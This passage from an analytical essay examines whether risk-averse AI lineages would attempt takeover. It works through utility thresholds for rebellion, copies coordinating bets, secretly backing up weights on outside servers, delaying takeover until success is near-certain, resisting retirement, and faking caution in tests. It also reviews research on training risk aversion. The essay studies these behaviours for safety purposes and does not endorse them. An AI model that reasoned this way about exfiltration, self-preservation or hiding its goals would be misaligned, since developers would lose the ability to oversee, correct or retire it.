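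Different company names are therefore weak evidence of variety, as the measurements of shared errors in the previous section also suggest. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better measure. They collected answers from 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much more space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together than separately, after correcting for which characters the answers contained. A smaller saving means the two models' answers share fewer patterns. They then tested whether the saving predicted how often the two models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions.

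Agreement on wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the most different ones. Choosing models with different patterns would therefore reduce the shared risk but not remove it, since even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. Differences in the meaning of the answers barely predicted agreement on wrong answers, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139, so someone who chose a second model because its answers seemed different might gain little protection.

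## Would a lineage that fears ruin seek less power?

A lineage that avoids ruin has good reason not to make a risky bid for control, as long as it can expect to keep what it has by behaving well. But the same caution can favor seeking power when good behavior looks just as dangerous, or when a bid is almost certain to succeed. Here, a lineage "fears" ruin if its models turn down gambles with a real chance of losing nearly everything, whether or not they feel anything.

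### The odds that would justify an attempt

Suppose a lineage holds 1 unit of resources and could try to seize more. Success would give it a million units. Failure would leave it with 0.001 units, perhaps a few copies that researchers keep for study.

A risk-neutral lineage compares averages, so it makes the attempt if its chance of success is above about one in a million. A lineage with logarithmic preferences counts factors of ten instead. Success is worth six of them and failure costs three, so it makes the attempt only if

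6p > 3(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success. That requires a p above one third. In general, if success multiplies the lineage's resources by G and failure divides them by L, the logarithmic threshold is

p = ln L / (ln L + ln G)

The table gives the approximate chance of success that different lineages would need.

| How the lineage values resources | Prize of a million, failure leaves 0.5 | Prize of a million, failure leaves 0.001 | Prize of a trillion, failure leaves 0.001 | Prize of a million, failure leaves nothing |
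|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (risk-neutral) | 1 in 2 million | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |
| By the square root | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| By the logarithm | 5% | 33% | 20% | certainty |
| By −1/resources | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9% | certainty |

Logarithmic caution therefore depends heavily on how much the lineage would lose by failing. If it would lose only half of what it has, a 5% chance of success would be enough. The required chance also falls as the prize grows, though slowly. If failure would leave the lineage with 0.001 units, the prize would have to exceed 10²⁷ units at a 10% chance of success. At a 1% chance, it would have to exceed 10²⁹⁷ units, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

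In the last row the threshold does not fall as the prize grows, because −1/resources can never rise above zero. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill for making AIs cautious about resources, treats such an upper limit as essential. Without one, some prize would always be large enough to make rebellion worthwhile, however slim its chances. They favor the utility function

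u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is wealth and α sets the degree of caution. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the chooser accepts the same gambles whether it is rich or poor. With an α of 0.01 per dollar, an AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe.

It is uncertain whether an AI would have anything like these preferences. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Carl Shulman expected selection to favor lineages that value their final share linearly. But in an abstract for a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, he argued that most utility functions, with a narrow class of exceptions, would make an AI risk-averse about resources. An AI that wants to prove a certain theorem, for example, has little use for a second galaxy. The two claims are compatible, because competition could favor linear preferences even if most goals imply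 risk aversion.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had already applied this kind of comparison to conflict with humans. An AI that is unsure of winning is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try, because it must weigh what cooperation offers against a gamble between victory and defeat. In a formal model described in Future of Life Institute's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, rational agents likewise trade only as long as trade brings them more than force would. The table shows how much the answer can depend on the agent's attitude to risk, even when the gains and losses stay the same.

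Some AI preferences would take few resources to satisfy completely. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 essay by Alex Mallen, gives the example of an AI that wants a high score for its work and does not care what happens afterward. If this AI already gets 99% of what it could want, and is 90% sure that its developer will keep providing it, it should attempt a takeover only if it puts the chance of success above 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. The calculation leaves out any other goals the AI may have. An AI that mostly wants high scores but also wants lasting power might focus more on power once it has its scores.

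Little is known about what current models want. Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having preferences of its own and declined to choose in one of two trials, but two trials cannot show whether the denial was accurate.

Even a cautious AI may misjudge its chances. *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Anna Salamon's talk on joint work with Shulman, begins with a confined AI that thinks it has an 80% chance of escaping. If success would bring a million units of resources and failure would leave 0.001, an AI with logarithmic utility would try to escape, while one whose utility was −1/resources would not. If the true chance were only 20%, the logarithmic AI would be making a mistake by its own standards, but the attempt could still do damage.

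### Whose ruin counts?

The argument so far assumes that the lineage makes decisions as a single agent, but separate instances would make them. Forethought distinguishes two extremes. An instance might care as much about resources that go to other copies of its weights as about resources it gets itself, or it might not care about the other copies at all.

Suppose 1,000 copies each control 1 unit, and one of them could steal another 10. If the theft fails, the developer might cut off only that copy, leaving it with 0.001 units. Or the developer might retrain or withdraw every copy, leaving each with 0.001 units. The table shows, for each case, how likely success would have to be for a copy with logarithmic utility to favor the theft.

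| What the instance values | Developer punishes only that copy | Developer punishes every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Its own resources | 74% | 74% |
| The total held by all copies | 9% | 99.9% |

When the developer punishes only the offender, an instance that cares about all the copies takes more risk than a selfish one. Losing one copy in a thousand barely changes the total, so the instance is almost risk-neutral about its own fate, which is also the attitude selection favors when risks are independent. If the developer instead punishes every copy, the risk is shared, and the same instance becomes extremely cautious. The selfish instance behaves the same under both policies because it loses the same amount either way.

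No known study has examined how AI copies respond to collective punishment, so this is an inference from the arithmetic. Companies sometimes act against all copies at once, as OpenAI did with its prototype after the Hugging Face attack. That can deter other models only if they know about it and care what happens to their own copies.

Retraining may leave the number of copies unchanged, so it need not count as ruin by the measure of fitness used for models. But successful retraining makes the tendency that led to the theft extinct, since the remaining copies no longer have it. An instance that cared about preserving its goals might therefore fear retraining as much as deletion.

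Having many copies also makes a mistaken attempt more likely. Suppose any copy could launch a bid for control on behalf of the whole lineage, and each would do so if it estimated the chance of success to be above one third. The true chance is 20%. If the copies' estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points, each copy has about a 0.4% chance of overestimating enough to act, but among 1,000 copies there is a 98% chance that at least one does. If the copies all shared the same error, the chance of any attempt would fall to about 0.4%, but in that case all the copies would act.

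### The many-copies argument

A cautious AI might abandon its caution after considering what its copies will do. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, makes a similar argument about moral decisions using evidential decision theory, which evaluates an option by what choosing it would reveal about the world, including things the choice does not cause. If many similar agents face similar gambles, one agent's choice is evidence about what the others choose. An impartial agent cares about distant results as much as nearby ones, so it should evaluate the total result of all these gambles. With enough independent gambles, the total is almost certain to be higher if everyone takes the option with the higher average. Even a risk-averse agent should then choose as if it were risk-neutral.

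Wilkinson's argument is about agents scattered across a vast universe, but its first step seems to fit copies of one model unusually well, because two instances with the same weights and similar inputs will often make similar choices. Copies could also get the same result without evidential decision theory if they agreed on a policy in advance.

Suppose 100 copies are each offered a bet on a fair coin toss that wins 200 or loses 100. Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a bet with these stakes, in dollars. The colleague refused, but was willing to take 100 such bets together. The copies' bets gain an average of 50 each, or 5,000 in total. If each copy has a separate coin, the group loses money only when 33 or fewer copies win, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2,300.

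If a single coin flip decides the outcome for all the copies, together they either gain 20,000 or lose 10,000. The chance of an overall loss is one half, however many copies there are.

This difference can reverse a decision. Suppose each copy starts with 150 and has logarithmic preferences. A copy that considers only itself refuses the bet, because the geometric mean of 350 and 50 is only about 132. If the copies instead value their combined 15,000, they should accept the bet when each copy has a separate coin, because they would almost certainly end up with between 15,500 and 24,500. They should refuse it when a single coin decides the outcome for all of them, because they would end up with either 35,000 or 5,000.

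Partial correlation weakens the argument gradually. If the copies share one coin with probability c and toss separate coins otherwise, these logarithmic copies should accept as long as c is below about 0.69. Copies that want above all to avoid a combined loss should refuse at much lower correlations. When c is 0.1, the chance of a combined loss is about 5%, and copies that would tolerate at most a 1% chance should refuse once c exceeds about 0.02.

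Wilkinson says the argument survives when outcomes depend on one another, provided the correlation fades toward zero between agents who are far enough apart. That seems plausible for strangers in distant galaxies but much less plausible for copies of one model, which share the same flaws in their weights wherever they run. The many-copies argument needs agents whose choices are correlated but whose luck is not, and whatever leads copies to make the same choices often causes them to fail in the same ways.

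A coordinated attempt to take over the world is a single shared risk, because the copies win or lose together, so the argument gives them no reason to be risk-neutral about it. A thousand small thefts of compute from different customers are closer to separate risks, and by the same argument, copies that are individually cautious could become more willing to attempt them. Collective punishment would change this, because all the copies would suffer if any one were caught.

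Some attitudes to risk are immune to the argument even when the coins are separate. An AI with constant absolute risk aversion refuses a gamble X if the average of e^(−αX) is greater than 1. For n independent gambles, the average for their total is the average for one gamble raised to the power n:

E[e^(−α(X₁ + … + Xₙ))] = (E[e^(−αX)])ⁿ

If one gamble gives a number above 1, so does any number of them together. With an α of 0.01, the coin toss gives about 1.43, so the AI refuses both one toss and 100, even though 100 tosses would almost certainly make money. Forethought counts this stability as an advantage, because thinking about its copies could not lead an AI to become reckless.

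The immunity holds for any finite number of copies. Wilkinson argues that with infinitely many independent gambles, the option with the higher average is certain to turn out better, so no attitude to risk can justify refusing it. A model has only finitely many running copies, but the infinite case would matter to an AI that also cared about distant agents and took its own choices as evidence about theirs.

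### Quiet ways to avoid ruin

An AI lineage that refuses a dramatic bid for control may still seek power in less risky ways. Suppose a lineage has a 10% chance that its developer will permanently withdraw it this year. It could secretly store a backup of its weights on an outside server, which would protect it unless the developer noticed and withdrew every copy at once. Suppose the chance of that is 5%. If the lineage cares only about avoiding ruin, it should make the backup, because that halves its risk. If its chance of withdrawal were only 2% without the backup, it should not make one, because that would raise the risk to 5%.

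The lineage in this example would turn down a takeover attempt with a 50% chance of success. Fear of ruin discourages that kind of power-seeking but encourages another kind, securing a backup. The backup could make later misconduct safer, since the developer could no longer end the lineage.

Fear of ruin may also delay a takeover attempt instead of preventing it. Suppose the chance of success is 30% now but will rise to 60% in one year, 90% in two and 99% in three, as the models become more capable. A failed attempt would end the lineage, a successful one would end all danger to it, and each year before the attempt there is a 10% chance that the developer permanently withdraws the models. A lineage that waits two years has a 0.9² × 0.9 ≈ 73% chance of surviving and succeeding, which is higher than if it acted earlier or a year later. If it never makes an attempt, its chance of lasting 20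 years is only 12%.

Making the lineage's position more secure gives only limited protection against a takeover attempt. If a lineage has a 1% chance of being withdrawn each year and never attempts a takeover, it has an 82% chance of lasting 20 years. It could raise that chance to 96% by waiting three years and then attempting a takeover that was almost certain to succeed. A lineage that cared only about survival would therefore still be dangerous unless people could keep its chance of a successful takeover from rising that high.

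Forethought accepts that its proposal does not work for AIs that are nearly certain of success. But it argues that less powerful AIs will come first, possibly including the same AI earlier in training, when it cannot rule out that an apparent opportunity is a test. People could use that period to get cautious AIs to help make later ones safe. This argument is reasonable if the period is long enough and the AIs have not already decided to wait.

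Developers could also select for patience by accident. The Redwood essay discusses a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in which a developer repeatedly catches a model misbehaving and trains it to stop. Each round removes the misconduct the developer can detect, leaving misconduct that is harder to see or that the model delays for longer. A lineage that will never seek control would then look the same to the developer as one that is waiting for a 99% chance of success.

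### Does control itself reduce risk?

A risk-averse AI might want control because the world is unpredictable. Suppose it cares about the number of paperclips in the world. Even if it cooperates and gets paid, many human decisions will affect how many paperclips exist in the long run. A successful takeover would protect its goal from those decisions, so a dislike of variance seems to give it a reason to try.

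Thornley and MacAskill reply that the unpredictability also makes a failed takeover worse. In their example, an AI that attempts a takeover has a 50% chance of succeeding and making 1,000 extra paperclips. If it cooperates, it has a 51% chance of receiving a payment. Without outside uncertainty, the payment must be enough for about 392.95 paperclips to make cooperation the better choice. Adding random swings, however large, to every outcome except a successful takeover raises the necessary payment only to about 393.18.

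The increase is small because very large swings make the AI care almost entirely about its chance of facing them with nothing, which is 50% if it attempts a takeover and 49% if it cooperates. If the chance of a successful takeover were 60% and the chance of payment still 51%, the same reasoning would favor the takeover. The result also depends on constant absolute risk aversion, under which a fixed payment reduces the harm from every loss by the same proportion. A small payment would help an AI with logarithmic utility less if it faced a very large loss.

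Forethought gives a similar reply to the worry that a cautious AI would take over to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe, which a successful takeover would prevent. A takeover attempt with a 50% chance of success lowers the chance of catastrophe to 10%. Cooperation leaves it at 20%, but in 51% of those cases the AI has received a payment it can use to offset some of the harm. The chance of a catastrophe with nothing to offset it is then 9.8%, which is lower than 10%, so the AI cooperates.

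This reply is weaker if the catastrophe is the lineage's own extinction, because earlier payments are no use to a lineage with no copies left. It would then attempt the takeover, which carries a 10% chance of extinction, rather than cooperate, which carries a 20% chance. But if a failed attempt would also end the lineage, the takeover would carry a 50% chance of extinction, and cooperation would again be safer. So the threat of withdrawal can deter a lineage that fears extinction only if the lineage is safer when it behaves well.

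### A lineage about to lose its place

That condition fails when a developer is about to replace a model anyway. In the first example of this section, cooperation let the lineage keep its 1 unit for certain. Suppose instead that there is a probability w that the developer will replace it, leaving it with 0.001, the same as after a failed attempt. The logarithmic threshold falls from one third to

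p = (1 − w)/3

If replacement is 90% likely, a 3.3% chance of success justifies an attempt. If replacement is certain, any chance of success is enough, because the lineage has nothing to lose. Forethought makes the same point about an AI that has different goals from its developer and expects to be modified or shut down as soon as it pursues them openly.

The prospect of replacement can also make a patient lineage act early. In the example where the chance of success rises from 30% to 99% over three years, waiting two years was best when the yearly chance of withdrawal was 10%. If the yearly chance of withdrawal is 60%, waiting one year lowers the overall chance of success from 30% to 24%, so the lineage does best by acting at once.

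According to Redwood Research, some existing models may have preferences about replacement, including a preference not to be retired. Storing a retired model's weights might be an inexpensive way to satisfy that preference. But storage discourages a last attempt only if the developer treats retired models better than those that rebelled. If retirement left a lineage with 0.1 units and failure left it with 0.001, the logarithmic threshold would be 22%, even if replacement were certain. If retirement and failure both left it with 0.001, the threshold would be zero.

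The model's incentive to rebel also depends heavily on what replaces it. If the successor inherits its weights, the model may be replaced without its lineage ending. A model that cares about its lineage could then still lose a great deal from a failed rebellion, because the developer might abandon the successor too. But if it cares only about its own weights, it may have no reason not to rebel.

Selection does little to discourage a final gamble by a lineage that would have ended anyway, since the gamble cannot reduce the number of its descendants. The dispute between Hanson and Shulman about such gambles therefore matters in practice. A lineage may have a long record of caution only because it had a future to protect.

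## Can developers train risk aversion, and would selection keep it?

Developers can train models to be cautious directly instead of waiting for selection to produce caution. In 2026, researchers trained small language models to turn down most long-shot gambles, including ones far larger than any in their training. The best of these models still took the long shot about 30% of the time when the stakes were highest. No known study has tested whether such caution survives later training or competition between models.

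### What kind of caution to aim for

In Forethought's proposal, caution is a failsafe. Thornley and MacAskill would still train an AI to be honest and to follow instructions. If that failed and the AI ended up with goals its developer never intended, its caution about resources would make it cheap to pay the AI to behave well.

In the previous section's example, an AI with the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw) and an α of 0.01 preferred a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe. The function gives a value of 0 to having nothing and close to 1 to having everything, so a 50% chance of a successful takeover is worth 0.5. A 51% chance that people will pay x dollars is worth more if

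0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds when x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18. If the AI discounts future income by 10% a year, an offer of $394 comes to about 10 cents a day.

The same deal would be far more expensive if the AI had logarithmic utility. Suppose a successful takeover is worth a quadrillion dollars (10¹⁵), and that an AI that fails or goes unpaid has $1 left. The table gives the payment the AI would need.

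| Chance that people pay | α = 0.01 | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $394 | about $510 trillion |
| 99% | $71 | about $38 million |

The logarithmic AI values every doubling of the prize equally, so its price keeps rising with the prize. The other AI gains almost nothing from money beyond the first several hundred dollars.

Constant absolute risk aversion is also easier to train, because the AI's choices do not depend on its wealth. An AI with logarithmic utility refuses the earlier coin toss, which wins $200 or loses $100, if it owns less than $200 and accepts it if it owns more. An AI with constant absolute risk aversion makes the same choice whatever it owns, so a trainer can tell which choice is correct without knowing how much the AI thinks it has, or whether it counts other copies' money as its own. Forethought considers this a major practical advantage.

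When copies share their luck, selection favors a different kind of caution, that of logarithmic utility. An AI with logarithmic utility never accepts an avoidable chance of total loss, whereas under Forethought's function total loss lowers utility by only a finite amount. An AI with Forethought's function and w dollars would stake them all on an unlimited prize if its chance of failure were below e^(−αw). With an α of 0.01 and $100, it would accept up to about a 37% chance of ruin. With $800, it would accept only about 0.03%, because it would have more to lose.

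An AI can also be too cautious. One with an α of 0.1 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than take a 51% chance of $394. An α of one in a million would avoid this but raise the price of cooperation to about $3.94 million. Forethought thinks even that could be affordable for a very capable AI, so developers would not need to hit an exact α.

### How to train it

Some of the methods Forethought suggests need only text, such as describing the AI as cautious in its training documents or training it on correct answers to imaginary gambles. Another method, activation steering, adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to push its choices toward caution.

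Two newer methods would pay the AI real money. In Resource Lottery Training, the AI chooses between small payoffs, such as a sure $4 or a 50% chance of $10. With an α of 0.01, the gamble is the right choice because the AI values it the same as a sure $4.88. An AI with these preferences is almost risk-neutral about such small sums, so we can learn little from its choices about how it would treat large ones.

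Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning instead adds payments to ordinary training. Leaving out discounting, the developer sets each payment so that

u(wealth after payment) − u(wealth before payment) = β × reward

where β is a fixed number. Suppose β is 0.1 and the AI starts with nothing. The first unit of reward then pays $10.54 and the fifth pays $18.23, because each extra dollar adds less utility as the AI gets richer. A plan that earns five units for certain pays about $69 in total. A plan with an even chance of one unit or nine pays either $10.54 or $230.26, an average of about $120. Both plans earn the same average reward, so training favors neither of them. An AI that pursued the highest average income would choose the second plan even if it earned slightly less reward, and training would discourage that choice.

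However, the payments leave the rewards unchanged, so an AI that ignored the money and pursued only reward would do equally well in training. The method can therefore discourage gambling for money without making the AI care about money, and offers of money would not influence an AI that does not care about it. The AI also learns nothing about risk from the method when a task has only two possible rewards, one for success and one for failure. For such tasks, Forethought suggests letting the AI bet on its own success.

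### From small gambles to enormous ones

Models can pick up a risk attitude quickly. In *Tell me about yourself*, a 2025 paper cited by Forethought, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 32 examples for one pass. Afterward, the model made risk-averse choices between gambles and described itself as risk-averse.

A harder problem is that developers can train only on small gambles, while the gamble that worries them is an attempt to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested how far risk aversion carries over from small gambles to larger ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on imaginary gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes of up to $10 million and on "astronomical" prizes, up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than those in training. Because such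 sums mean little in today's economy, the researchers told the model to treat them as correspondingly large amounts of resources. In each question, one option stood for cooperating with people and another for rebelling.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, reused most of these methods and give the sizes of the training sets.

| Method | Training examples | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
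|---|---|---|
| No risk training | none | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 worked answers | 70% |
| Tie training | 1,000 worked answers, 300 of them to questions with two or more equally good options | 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | 600 pairs of a cautious and a risk-neutral answer | 52% |
| Activation steering | not given | 39% |

Results were similar for a smaller and a larger Qwen model and for models from Google and Meta. Qwen3-8B's score on a general knowledge test did not fall significantly. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to score reasoning rather than choose gambles, and it scored correctly cautious reasoning higher than the alternatives 99.6% of the time. A model that scores answers this reliably could supply rewards for training other models.

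In one of the medium-stakes training questions, the AI has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between two options. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, the second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and both otherwise lose the $70,000. The average gain is $14,280 for the first option and $678,800 for the second. With an α of 0.01, the first option is correct, because at these stakes the choice depends almost entirely on the chance of the large loss, which is 14% for the first option and 22% for the second.

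Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. If an AI had an independent 30% chance of rebelling at each opportunity, it would pass up ten opportunities in a row only about 3% of the time. The average failure rate also doesn't show whether copies fail on the same questions. If they all fail on the same 30%, the whole lineage would rebel at once in some situations, whereas if each copy fails at random, some copies would rebel at almost any opportunity. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by giving each question to many copies.

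### When the questions change

Dhoot and colleagues suspected that models trained on menus of gambles might rely on the format of the questions, so they tried describing a cautious character instead. They wrote sets of first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave these to one copy of a model as standing instructions. A second copy, without the statements, answered 960 open-ended questions about subjects such as personal finance and charity. None of the questions included a menu of two options with stated probabilities. Training then made the second copy's answers more like those the first would give.

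Dhoot and colleagues compared these character-trained models with menu-trained ones on questions in new formats. Some questions embedded the choice in a larger task, and others gave the odds in words or asked the model to divide a budget. With the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the menu-trained versions. With Google's two Gemma models, menu training did as well or better. The comparison somewhat favors character training, because it used the best of 12 character-trained versions of each model but only one run of each rival method.

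The failures included both too much risk-taking and too much caution. Menu-trained models often put all of a budget into the gamble when they had to divide it. The larger character-trained Gemma model was too cautious on every question where the gamble was the better choice.

Character training also increased all four models' preference for smaller, sooner rewards over larger, later ones. This could affect takeover attempts, because an impatient AI has less reason to wait years for a good opportunity but is also less deterred by the prospect of losing future payments.

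All these models chose between imaginary prizes, usually with stated odds. A real opportunity to seize power would not come with stated odds, and an AI that wanted power might give cautious answers in tests to get released. Training cannot safely include such opportunities, so any method of this kind has to rely on caution carrying over from imaginary choices to real ones.

### How cautious are models already?

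Ordinary training already affects risk attitudes. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) tested 50 language models on economic decisions and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made models more risk-averse. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. The risk aversion persisted under prompts meant to counter it, and it affected the models' economic forecasts.

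A model can become more cautious and still not be cautious enough, as Qwen3-8B's original 2% shows. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, compared 20 models with human volunteers and found that risk attitudes differed between models trained to reason at length and conversational models.

A model can also reach a cautious answer through a different process than a cautious person would use. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the game from the St. Petersburg paradox discussed earlier and found that models can make humanlike decisions without humanlike mechanisms. Such a model might stop behaving like a cautious person in a situation that its tests did not cover.

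### Objections to cautious AIs

Critics have objected that caution might only delay a takeover attempt, as with the patient lineage described earlier. Forethought replies that people could get help from weaker AIs before then, but this requires those AIs to accept deals. A sufficiently cautious AI might refuse, since a deal could require it to admit to misaligned goals, which is itself a risk.

Another objection is that people might be better off if misaligned AIs gambled early and lost. A failed takeover attempt would alarm governments and the public more than a report that an AI had accepted money in a laboratory. But an AI would be tempted only if it had some chance of success, and an attempt that went far enough to convince skeptics would probably have had a higher chance. If ten AIs each made an attempt with a 1% chance of success, there would be almost a 10% chance that at least one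 succeeded. Deals also give evidence that others can check. Anyone with access to the AI could give it $100, tell it to donate the money to a certain charity, and see whether it obeyed. I think the critics are right about which evidence would be more persuasive, but a 10% chance of disaster is a very large risk to take for it.

Caution could also make AIs less useful, but Forethought replies that most hedge fund traders are risk-averse with their own money, yet their bonuses lead them to take more risk with the fund's. An AI could also be cautious with its own resources and take more risks with a customer's. Caution might even make some work cheaper. If finishing a safety task would lower an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe as compensation, but an AI with an α of 0.01 would do the task for $1.99.

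Payment works less well when people cannot judge the result. An AI paid as soon as its employers like its advice has a reason to flatter them. Forethought proposes paying later, when people can evaluate the work. If that took five years, the $394 offer would have to rise to about $633. The AI would also have to believe that people would still be able and willing to pay then.

A final worry is that outsiders could manipulate a cautious AI. Bribes should not work well, because the AI cares much more about an offer's credibility than its size, so even an offer of the whole universe could not outbid a developer's smaller but more credible one. Threats may work better. In another of Forethought's examples, an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones would give up a near-certain gain of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. A stranger could exploit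 this with a threat that was only slightly believable.

The proposal's defenders reply that the AI would compare how likely the worst outcome is under each choice. A developer can watch its AI closely, punish it for giving in to threats and test it with fake ones, so giving in might be more dangerous than refusing. This seems right when the developer can offset the threatened harm, but less so when the harm is too large for any compensation to matter.

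### Discarding the models that accept deals

If a commercial developer offered its models money to reveal any misaligned goals and some accepted, it would more likely retrain those models until they stopped accepting than release them. One critic of the proposal warned that this retraining might select for worse motives.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 candidate models have the intended goals, 16 have misaligned goals but accept deals, and four have misaligned goals and refuse deals because they hope for more. If the developer discards the 16, the four make up 4.8% of the remaining models, up slightly from 4%, and the total share of misaligned models falls from 20% to 4.8%.

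Retraining the 16 could do more harm. If it gave half of them the intended goals and taught the other half to refuse deals, 12 of the 100 models would be misaligned and unwilling to take deals, three times as many as before. If it corrected nine in ten, the figure would be only 5.6. The danger depends on whether retraining changes a model's goals or only its willingness to reveal them, and no study cited here has measured this.

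Later models might also learn what happened to earlier ones. If accepting a deal ends a model's release, a model that cares about its lineage has a strong reason to refuse, whatever the payment. A developer could weaken this reason by keeping its promises and continuing to run models that accept deals for research, a use Forethought suggests.

### Would competition remove caution?

If AIs could invest their own money and use the profits to run more copies, selection would work against constant absolute risk aversion. On the earlier even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, a Kelly bettor stakes 20% of its wealth, while an AI with an α of 0.01 stakes about $20 however rich it is. If both start with $100, their first bets are almost the same, but after 120 wins and 80 losses, the Kelly bettor has about $5,600 and the AI about $910. From then on, the AI gains about $4 per bet on average, while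 the Kelly bettor's wealth keeps growing by about 2% per bet.

Forethought counts this slow growth as a safety feature, because an AI that avoids risky investments will find it hard to gain power through wealth. But slow growth would also make cautious lineages rare in any economy where wealth determined the number of copies. The proposal therefore works best while people decide how many copies run, rather than letting the AIs' earnings determine it.

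Customers see what an agent does with their money but have little reason to care how it treats its own. If developers could make an AI cautious with only its own resources, customers might not push them to remove that caution. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Dhoot and colleagues, however, the trained caution partly spread to gambles with a user's money. Customers who wanted bold agents would notice, and developers might respond by removing the caution altogether.

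Adjustable caution could avoid this conflict. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes a single model whose degree of caution people can change during use, without retraining. The characters in Dhoot and colleagues' experiment likewise adopt whatever α their operator sets. But such a setting might create another conflict, because caution could remain in a model's weights through many generations while most customers switched it off.

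Some customers will want cautious agents, especially after a disaster, but they may not learn about rare disasters in time. Suppose a bold agent does 5% more useful work than a cautious one, but on one task in 10,000 it causes damage worth 1,000 tasks. The damage averages 10% of the value of the work, so the bold agent is worse overall. Yet about 90% of customers who give it 1,000 tasks will see no disaster and will conclude that it is better. Customers who shared their records, or an insurer that paid for the damage, would be less likely to make this mistake.

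Caution about bad answers can improve a model's performance more directly. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small, older models trained to avoid their worst outputs did better over the full set of prompts than models trained in the usual way. A market could easily favor such models. But a model that avoids offensive text might still gamble with its own resources.

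Later training might also reduce a model's caution. Forethought points out that most training steps have to go toward capability, and that the attitudes this training rewards could clash with the caution a developer had tried to instill. The experiments described above have no reported results on how further capability training affects a model's caution.

| Pressure | Likely effect on caution | Evidence |
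|---|---|---|
| Training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty | Increases it in economic tests | Measured in 50 models |
| Capability training on average reward | May wear away caution about resources | The objective is standard, but its effect on trained caution is conjecture |
| Developers withdrawing models that misbehave | Favors caution about whatever caused the withdrawal | Withdrawals have happened, but their effect on later models' attitudes is conjecture |
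| Customers preferring bold agents | Reduces it if it affects their work | Conjecture |
| Discarding models that accept deals | May leave models that hide their goals | Conjecture |
| AIs using their profits to run more copies | Removes constant absolute risk aversion | Follows from the mathematics of growth, but applying it to AI is conjecture |

### An experiment to separate the pressures

Researchers could separate several of these pressures by starting with different versions of one model. Dhoot and colleagues have already trained suitable versions. Besides the cautious characters, these include a risk-neutral one, a risk-seeking one, and one that looks after a small town's mineral collection and has no stated attitude to risk.

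The first stage would give every version the same further capability training and test each version's caution at intervals. The versions would not compete, so any decline would be due to training. The tests would have to be precise, because with 200 questions a score of 70% has a standard error of about three percentage points. A model that lost a twentieth of its caution in each round would fall from 70% to 66.5% after one round, which could be sampling error, but to 42% after ten.

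In the second stage, the weights would stay fixed while the versions competed for simulated customers, who would decide how many copies of each to run in the next round. In some trials all the copies would face the same hidden problem, and in others each would face its own. The researchers would also vary whether one serious failure removed every copy or only the copy that failed. If the theory of shared risk applies, cautious versions should gain most when failures are shared, and bold versions when failures are independent.

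The effect of discarding models that accept deals needs a separate test. Researchers could give some models a hidden goal, offer all models payment for revealing such goals, and retrain those that accept until they refuse. They could then let the retrained models spend money without apparent supervision. If the models still spent it on the hidden goal, retraining would have taught them to refuse deals without removing that goal.
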